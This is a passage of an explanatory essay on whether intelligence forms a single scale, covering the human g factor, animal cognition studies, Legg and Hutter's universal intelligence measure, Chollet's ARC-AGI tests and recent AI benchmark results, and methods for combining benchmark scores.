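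When abilities are correlated, rankings depend less on how each test is weighted. For example, two examiners might combine scores from the same three tests, one giving the first test a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and the other giving the 0.6 to the third test. If the tests correlate at 0.5, the examiners' overall scores correlate at 0.89. If the tests are unrelated, the overall scores correlate at only 0.64, and the examiners will disagree much more often about who ranks higher.

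### How strong is the human evidence?

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published the most thorough survey of human abilities, for which he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data with consistent methods. He arranged the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow skills, such as memory for lists of words. These cluster into about eight broad abilities, including visual perception, processing speed and *fluid intelligence*, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so he placed a general factor at the top.

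Most of Carroll's data came from Western countries, so the pattern might have been a product of Western schooling. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham tested this by running a factor analysis on each of 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries, covering 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, the analysis first produced several factors, but these were correlated and yielded a single higher factor. The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as in Western samples. Many of these people had attended school, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of human nature from those of education, but the pattern clearly does not depend on one culture.

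Different sets of tests also lead to nearly the same factor. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three large batteries of tests that 436 adults had taken. Different psychologists had designed the batteries around different theories, yet the three general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. Critics can object that psychologists tend to choose similar kinds of test, but within that range, a person's place on the general factor hardly depends on which tests they take.

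In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report that the general factor usually accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in human test scores. They also report that it predicts success at school and work, health and survival better than any single specific ability. The other 60 per cent of the variance comes from narrower groups of abilities, individual tests and error, so plenty of people can be excellent at one thing and mediocre at another.

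### One cause, many bonds or mutual help

Spearman's explanation was that people differ in one underlying resource, a kind of mental energy, which every mental task uses. Current candidates for this resource include the efficiency of the brain and *working memory*, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and *g*. If a single resource accounts for half the variance in each of three tests, and the rest is unique to each test, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, as in the worked example.

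The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised before 1920 that the same correlations could arise without any such resource. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called *bonds*, and that each test draws on a large sample of them. If there are 1,000 independent bonds and each test uses 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250. If a person's score is the total strength of the bonds that a test uses, the correlation between two tests is the fraction they share, 250/500, or about 0.5. A general factor appears in these results too, but it reflects the overlap between tests, and no single bond affects them all.

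Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. In a simplified version of their model, each ability eventually reaches the level

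*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + *m* × (sum of the other abilities)

where *K*ᵢ is the level it would have reached alone and *m* is the strength of the help. Let there be three abilities whose *K* values vary equally and are unrelated across people. With *m* at 0.2, the finished abilities correlate at exactly 0.5.

So three different kinds of mind can produce identical test results, and nobody can choose between them by calculating the general factor more carefully. The links between *g* and genes or brain size don't settle the matter either, because genes could affect a shared resource, many separate bonds, or the abilities that support one another.

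Studies that follow people over time are more informative. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues analysed the scores of 785 adolescents and young adults who took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice. Those with better vocabularies at the start improved more at reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, whereas a fixed common resource does not, at least without further assumptions. But the study only observed these changes, so something else could have caused both. Experiments that train working memory would be a stronger test, but Burkart and colleagues note that only some have raised general intelligence, and that participants may just have learned better strategies.

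What a high overall score means depends on the explanation. On Spearman's account, the score measures how much a person has of a single thing, and we could ask how much of it another kind of mind has. On the other two accounts, the score is more like an economic index, such as a country's average price level. An index can be very useful for comparing similar countries, but it need not reflect a single underlying thing that a very different economy could have a lot of.

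### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The best-known alternative to *g* came from the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose book *Frames of Mind* (1983) described seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. To identify an intelligence, Gardner asked whether brain damage could destroy the ability while sparing others, whether some people were prodigies at it, and whether it had a plausible evolutionary history. He paid little attention to correlations between tests.

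Those are good reasons to believe that the mind has distinct parts, but they do not show that the parts vary independently from one person to the next. Hearts and lungs are distinct organs, and either can fail alone, but people with healthy hearts tend to have healthy lungs.

In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. If he was right, tests of the same intelligence should have correlated strongly, and tests of different ones hardly at all. Instead, the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests mostly correlated with one another and contributed to a large general factor. The bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to it. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic even when they were meant to measure something else. That may be true, but he has not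 produced a set of tests in which scores for different intelligences are as weakly correlated as his theory requires.

Musical ability seems very different from schoolwork, yet Spearman found that the two were correlated. Among about 22 preparatory-school boys, musical ranking correlated at 0.55 with marks in academic subjects and at 0.40 with the ability to tell notes apart. With so few boys, the difference between the two figures means little, but there is little sign of a separate musical intelligence in these results. Gardner's list is easier to defend as a reminder of what ordinary intelligence tests leave out. A test of whether a machine had surpassed people in "virtually all domains" would need to cover more than puzzles and vocabulary.

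### The ladder in the laboratory

Researchers who compare species cannot assume that animals differ from one another as people do. For a long time, many of them assumed that species could be ranked on a ladder of nature, from lower to higher. They tested fish, rats, cats and monkeys on the same kind of learning problem and treated any improvement from fish to monkey as a record of how intelligence had evolved.

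William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this practice in a 1969 paper subtitled *Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. Monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. All three share ancestors, and the rat's line has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated. Hodos and Campbell argued that researchers who want to learn how an ability evolved in one lineage must choose species whose relationships allow them to infer what the common ancestors were like. Researchers should compare animals with different ways of life if they want to learn what an ability is for.

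Some animals might still be better than others at most tasks, but in the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail pointed out how hard this is to show. An animal may fail a test because it cannot see the difference between two signs, dislikes the reward or has the wrong sort of limbs. He reviewed the experiments and concluded that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two groups of non-human vertebrates. Few researchers now draw so strong a conclusion, but his objection applies to every comparison between species.

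### Do some species do better at everything?

Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a factor that describes differences within a species and *G* for one that describes differences between species. The best evidence for *G* comes from primates. In 2006, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined the results of many laboratory studies covering about two dozen genera of non-human primates. Some genera, led by the great apes, consistently outperformed others across different kinds of task, and there was little sign that any genus excelled at one kind but did poorly at the rest. Later studies, such as *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, have used the combined result as a general score for each genus.

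In 2007, Deaner and colleagues compared these scores with measures of the brain. Brain size predicted the scores best. The *encephalisation quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, did much worse. This helps explain why capuchin monkeys are less clever than chimpanzees despite having a higher quotient, an example from Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence*.

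In direct tests of several species, how they compared depended on the kind of task. Esther Herrmann and colleagues developed 16 tasks and gave them to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. According to Burkart and colleagues' summary of the results, the children and the chimpanzees did equally well at tasks about space, quantity and cause, and both beat the orangutans. The children did far better at social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration.

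*A Modular Mind*, a 2012 study by Federica Amici and colleagues, reanalysed the scores of individual animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks. Differences between species accounted for 17 per cent of the variance, and differences specific to a type of task accounted for another 17 per cent. The paper also describes an experiment with macaques and baboons in which a general factor did not explain how the species differed. So primate species that do well at one task tend somewhat to do well at others, but this tendency leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

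Comparisons become harder outside the primates. In the largest experiment of this kind, published in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In the *cylinder task*, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to reach round to the end again instead of grabbing at the visible food. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal got used to finding food in one place and then watched someone move it to another. Looking in the old place counted as a mistake.

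Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size was the best predictor, as in Deaner's work. The size of their social groups made little difference. But the sample included few birds, and ranking species by brain size doesn't work for crows and their relatives. They did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*), and the ravens made no mistakes. Birds pack their neurons tightly, so the number of neurons might have been a better basis for ranking. But parrots also have many neurons, and they did much worse than ravens on the same task.

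*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers two explanations for parrots' poor results on the cylinder task. Parrots may be bad at stopping a movement, or the task may be a bad measure of that ability. Parrots are among the best animals at another kind of self-control, passing up a small reward now for a larger one later. It is therefore hard to rank species even on self-control, let alone on intelligence.

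On the other task, A-not-B, monkeys and apes were the only group that beat chance, and brain size predicted success only among them, according to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, which reanalysed MacLean's data. The comparison included just three species of bird. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that MacLean's results do not show how self-control evolved. Failing to reach round a tube is a mistake about how to move rather than a preference for a small reward over a large one.

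Some animals are also good at one task but bad at a closely related one. Dornhaus gives the example of reed warblers, which can distinguish their own eggs from those that cuckoos lay in their nests by extremely subtle differences. Yet if a cuckoo chick hatches, they feed it even though it looks nothing like their own young. This is probably because warblers so rarely let a cuckoo's egg hatch that there has been little evolutionary pressure to recognise the chick. Dornhaus concludes that one cognitive skill is a poor predictor of whether a species has others. If that holds generally, most distantly related species can't be clearly ranked by intelligence, although a chimpanzee may still outperform a lemur at nearly everything.

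### Is there a general factor within other species?

A separate question is whether some animals of a species are cleverer than others, such as some mice than other mice. Researchers test this by giving many animals of one species the same set of tasks, as psychologists do with people. Burkart and colleagues reviewed dozens of such studies. The table shows five of them, and one column gives the highest value the average correlation between tasks could have had, calculated from the formula for the first component.

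| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Share of the first component | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Bowerbirds (2011 study) | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
| Bowerbirds (2013 study) | 11 | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |

The shares are close to the 40 per cent that Burkart and colleagues give for people, but partly because the batteries are short. Even six unrelated tasks would give a share of at least 17 per cent, and with only 11 birds, chance would usually make it much higher. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* points out that in three earlier studies with six tasks each, between 6 and 12 of the 15 pairs of tasks correlated below 0.25.

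The best evidence comes from mice, because researchers have tested many more of them. Mice that did well on the standard set of learning tasks also had better working memories. In one study, they were better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. Differences in fear, stress and physical ability did not explain the factor. The results for great apes conflict. Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in their chimpanzees or in the children. Because *g* is well established in humans, their method apparently missed it in the children and could presumably miss it in apes too. William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees on a slightly different version of the same battery and did find a general factor. The results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

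Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). An animal's performance on one task would therefore explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in its performance on another. If *g* accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in people's test scores, two human tests typically correlate at about 0.4, so one explains about 16 per cent of the variance in the other. Poirier and colleagues call the support for general intelligence in animals relatively weak.

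Others have read much the same data as stronger evidence for a general factor. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) cites a reanalysis in which such a factor accounted for 30 per cent of the variance across 12 kinds of animal. The two results are compatible, because seven tasks that correlated at 0.185 would give a first component with a 30 per cent share. Most of the disagreement is about what to call a pattern of that size.

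Spearman's correction gives another reason not to dismiss the weak correlations. Animals cannot follow instructions, and they may be hungry, frightened or bored during a test, so their scores may be unreliable. If two measurements of the same skill correlated at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 between different skills would imply a true one of 0.37, close to the human figure. The pheasants in the colour-discrimination study did perform inconsistently, and their scores correlated only weakly even between very similar tasks. Until researchers repeat each test often enough to measure its reliability, they cannot tell from low average correlations whether animals have many separate abilities or one ability and noisy scores.

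Even strong correlations would not show what produced them. Arden and Zietsch (2017) made this objection to Burkart and colleagues in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. For example, a healthy, well-fed animal might do better at everything than a sick one. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* likewise describes the common factor found in dogs as "only a statistical construct" until further tests show what it measures. The same pattern might also have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the suggestion that animals complete a set of tests mainly by learning associations, while people look for rules.

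### From differences among people to differences between minds

The general factor describes how members of a population differ. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that it does not measure how general any one mind is. A population of narrow minds could have a very strong general factor if the minds that were better at one of their few skills were also better at the others.

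The honeybee data illustrate this. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues extracted a factor from bees' scores on three learning tasks and found that it accounted for 46.8 per cent of the variance with colours and 52.3 per cent with smells. The average in Warne and Burningham's human samples was 45.9 per cent. Nobody would infer that bees have slightly more general intelligence than people. (The samples were also tiny, at about 29 and 21 bees, and the factor was nearly identical to the score on the simplest of the three tasks.)

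A strong general factor within each of two groups does not let us rank one group against the other. Suppose three people score (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) on tests of arithmetic and conversation, while three machines score (10, 0), (11, 1) and (12, 2). Within each group the two scores correlate perfectly, so we can rank the people by one number and the machines by another. But every machine is better than every person at arithmetic and worse at conversation, and across all six the correlation is −0.79. Benchmark data can help show whether real AI systems have a general factor of their own, but finding one would not by itself make their scores comparable with ours.

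The *g* factor also leaves out whatever all members of a group can do. If everyone passes a test, its scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation, recognise a friend from behind and guess why someone is upset, so these abilities contribute little to the differences that *g* summarises. Yet they are among the clearest differences between people and crows, and for decades they also separated people from computers. A scale built from differences between people can therefore be excellent for comparing people and still omit most of what a human mind does.

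## Can one score be defined for every possible mind?

To rank a person against a fly or a chatbot, we need a measure that isn't based on differences among people. The most serious attempt at one is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They collected expert definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then turned into a formula.

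### Universal intelligence

The formula gives an agent π a score, written Υ(π):

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An environment is anything that responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward. Examples include chess and a maze with food at the end. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

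V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The reward serves as the goal, much as food does when researchers test an animal that cannot follow instructions.

K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A list of a trillion coin flip results almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

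The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of Occam's razor.

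The formula puts simple programs in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learners, because chess is a single environment with a fairly small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

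In theory, this measure does everything a single scale should. It gives every agent a number, so we can compare any two agents and say how far apart they are.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by generating random programs, using them as environments and averaging each agent's results. Their test ranked several simple learning programs in roughly the expected order. But they had to choose a programming language before they could generate the environments.

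### Why the programming language matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent P gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, and agent Q does the reverse. The shortest programs for the first and second environments are 1 and 2 bits long in language A, and 2 and 1 bits long in language B.

| | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Score of P | Score of Q |
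|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Language B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

P is the more intelligent agent in language A, and Q is in language B. Neither agent has changed.

Computer scientists usually don't worry about the choice of language, because a program in one can run in another through a translator. Switching languages therefore adds at most the length of the translator to K. A 100-bit translator adds little to the complexity of a string that needs a million bits. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

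Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the language can be chosen so that AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores as close to zero as you like while other agents score close to 1.

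The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. In a suitably chosen language, this environment has a very short program, so it gets 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is some language in which it scores very close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen pattern of behaviour, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent deviates.

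These languages are obviously rigged, but ruling them out by allowing only natural ones requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried ranking languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Allowing only languages with short translators to and from a standard one would require somebody to choose the standard, and it might not exclude the rigged languages anyway. In the construction that favours a chosen behaviour, ordinary programs can need only about ten extra bits to run on the rigged machine, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short if the behaviour is simple.

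Dominance needs no weights, but it can't rank every possible mind either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when the list contains every computable environment, so a person does not dominate a worm, or even a coin. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both to that situation, then rewards one forever and punishes the other.

This theorem rules out only rankings that make no assumptions about which environments count. It depends on including environments designed solely to punish a particular choice, which nobody has in mind when they say that people are more intelligent than worms.

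### Is simplicity the right thing to reward?

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the weights would be peculiar. A realistic simulation of a hospital needs a far longer program than noughts and crosses, and a program only 1,000 bits longer gets about 10³⁰¹ times less weight. Two agents could therefore differ enormously in their ability to run a hospital and have scores that agree to 300 decimal places.

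A high score might still predict how well an agent would cope with the hospital, since doing well in a huge range of simple environments arguably requires being an excellent learner. But that prediction would need checking like any other. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses. They wondered whether some existing learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than we do.

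*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the aim of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. This objection seems right. Even if preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to form beliefs, it does not follow that success in simple worlds matters more.

Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Nobody could predict what will happen in it, but an agent that does nothing still gets a perfect score. Conversely, a simple task can be hard. "Find the two prime factors of this number" takes only a few words to state, but if the number is large enough, no known method on an ordinary computer will finish in a lifetime.

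### No free lunch

Weighting every problem equally, which might look fairer when the list of problems is finite, makes all methods tie. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems of a given kind, no method of searching for the best answer outperforms any other, including random search. This is one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples, which a small case can illustrate.

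A program sees the first two digits of each of the eight possible three-digit binary sequences and has to guess the third. One program always repeats the second digit, so it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. Another always guesses the opposite of the second digit, so it is right for the other four. No rule can get more than four right, because each opening pair occurs twice, once followed by 0 and once by 1.

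The two programs tied only because every sequence had equal weight. If 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as each of the other sequences, the repeating program is right two thirds of the time and the switching program one third.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used these theorems to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, which he later reissued on The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorems cover all possible problems, regardless of how likely each one is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", under which adapting a brain or network to one task handicaps it at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other species in that species' own habitat. Although one can define such an organism, nobody could build it, because it would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade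 and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

Hoel's evidence from AI was that networks trained on one task did badly at others, and that none of the programs in a study by Julian Togelius did well across a set of computer games. He has since added that single systems can now do well at many tasks, and that he expects AI with human-level generality in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

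The theorems give him little help, because our world is not a random draw from all possible problems. Nearly all long sequences of digits have no pattern, but weather, prices and sentences have many. A method that exploits those patterns does better than others on problems that people actually meet. The theorems imply that it must do worse on other problems, but nobody may ever meet those. The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure for the same reason, since it doesn't weight all problems equally.

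The looser principle resembles the engineering maxim that Kelly cites and can be answered the same way, since a machine does not have to beat every specialist to surpass people. And a mind must trade one ability for another only if it already makes the best possible use of its resources. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that some machines can be very fast even though the speed of light limits them all.

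### Chollet's alternative: efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to something that most tests have in common, which is that they measure skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, either by programming the answers in or by providing unlimited practice. Deep Blue's chess, for example, came from its programmers. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details about different courses of training, his formula is:

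intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Priors* are what the system already knows that is relevant to the task, and *experience* is the information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the task requires much that the training did not cover. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game. One starts with 80 units of relevant knowledge and needs 20 units of experience, while the other starts with 10 and needs 50. The second is more intelligent on this measure because it used 60 units in total and the first used 100, even though the second needed more experience.

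Chollet thought any test of general intelligence had to specify a range of tasks, and he chose the human range rather than trying to cover every possible mind. His formula also explicitly includes the value somebody puts on each task. Like Legg and Hutter, he defines his quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

### The ARC-AGI tests

To make the idea testable, Chollet created a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls *core knowledge*, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of limited use. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of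 the same kind.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what the goal is, and plan a way to reach it.

AI systems have improved quickly at these tests. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.20 a puzzle. A system that repeatedly revised its answers scored 54 per cent, at $30 a puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's contest with 91.25 per cent. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03 per cent.

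Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* records. By early December the results were:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |
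| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

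*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent in September to the software around it. That understates the model's contribution. Human players also remember their recent thoughts, and erasing those thoughts after each move would not make the test a purer measure of their intelligence. But anyone scoring a mind must first decide what belongs to it, and here that decision changes a model's score by 30 points or more. It also affects the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up.

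### How much of Chollet's measure do the tests capture?

ARC Prize counts the moves each player needs. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and it did so by writing down each game's rules in its own symbolic shorthand. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system, which tests a guess about the rules with a short series of moves, then records the guess as confirmed or ruled out. This system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games.

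So within a new game, the best machines now learn from less experience than most people do. Chollet thought machines lacked this ability. But counting moves covers only part of his formula, because it leaves out what the player knew beforehand. A language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and its developers may have trained it on similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their training had covered a subject. People bring to a game whatever evolution built into their brains, plus decades of handling objects. Nobody has measured these two kinds of prior knowledge in the same units, so nobody knows whether people or machines score higher on the full formula.

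The difference between skill and learning efficiency could matter even among machines. On the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's system scored 87.22 per cent using a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model with 76 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent. The larger system has far more skill, but it is unclear whether it also learns more efficiently, because it started with far more knowledge. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a guide to efficiency, but that cost reflects the price of computing, which falls every year, rather than the amount of information a system needed.

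An ARC-AGI score is also a poor measure of how a machine compares with people overall. The foundation designs each test to expose the remaining gap between AI and human abilities, and replaces it as the gap closes. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but choosing tasks because people do them better makes machines look worse than a representative sample would. A low score on the next version will not mean that AI has become less capable.

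### Measuring by difficulty

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposes organising tests by how hard the tasks are. Psychologists usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, which doesn't help to compare species or machines. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he bases difficulty on the computational work needed to find an acceptable solution, with each extra unit on his scale doubling the work. A bicycle lock with four digits has 10,000 settings and one with five has 100,000, so for a thief who has to try them all, the second is about 3.3 units harder. The exact figure depends on the computer, but not on which animals find the task easy.

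We can then plot a mind's success rate against difficulty. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take two numbers from this curve. *Capability* is the area under it, and *generality* is how sharply it drops. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do all the verbal ones and none of the spatial ones. Both have a capability of 5, and a single average would not distinguish them, but the first is much more general because it fails only when tasks get too hard for it.

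The scale of difficulty gives the marks for different tasks a common unit, but we still have to choose which tasks to include. If four fifths of the tasks at each level were verbal, the second system's capability would rise from 5 to 8 while the first system's stayed the same. Perhaps for this reason, Hernández-Orallo has not insisted on one number in his more recent work. In 2025, he, Lexin Zhou and many colleagues rated the questions in 20 AI benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands. Each AI model gets a profile of abilities, each measured in units of difficulty.

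### Where the choice of values comes in

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that weightings are arbitrary therefore applies to mathematical definitions too. A formula can rank every possible mind, but only after somebody has chosen a language, a set of tasks or a value for each task. The mathematics makes that choice explicit, so others can change it and see whether the ranking holds.

Part of the choice is factual, because we can find out which problems people and machines meet and leave out environments that only penalize a particular first move. But we can't tell how much a problem matters from how common it is. Doctors see far more colds than cases of meningitis, yet we wouldn't judge them mainly by how well they treat colds. Two people could agree on what a machine can do and how often each task comes up, and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than a person, because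 one cares more about scientific discovery and the other about raising children. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows the same disagreement, since it refers to "domains of interest" without specifying whose interest counts.

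## Do AI systems differ mainly along one dimension?

An AI language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too, so disagreements about which abilities to value matter less when ranking these models. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Two human mental tests typically correlate at about 0.4.

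A single number can therefore carry a lot of information about a language model. Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis both publish such a number.

### From many scores to one number

A plain average of benchmark scores will not do, because models rarely take the same tests. Developers lose interest in a test once their models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating how hard each test is at the same time as how capable each model is. Epoch AI's index uses their formula:

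expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. As *C* rises from far below *D* to far above it, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. The slope α sets how steep the curve is, and it is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a model then tends to fail most of them or pass most of them.

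Ho and colleagues gave the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it. The table applies the formula to three OpenAI models, using their published capabilities. The second test is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
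| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

The 1.05-unit difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a gap of 10 points on the easy test and 55 on the hard one.

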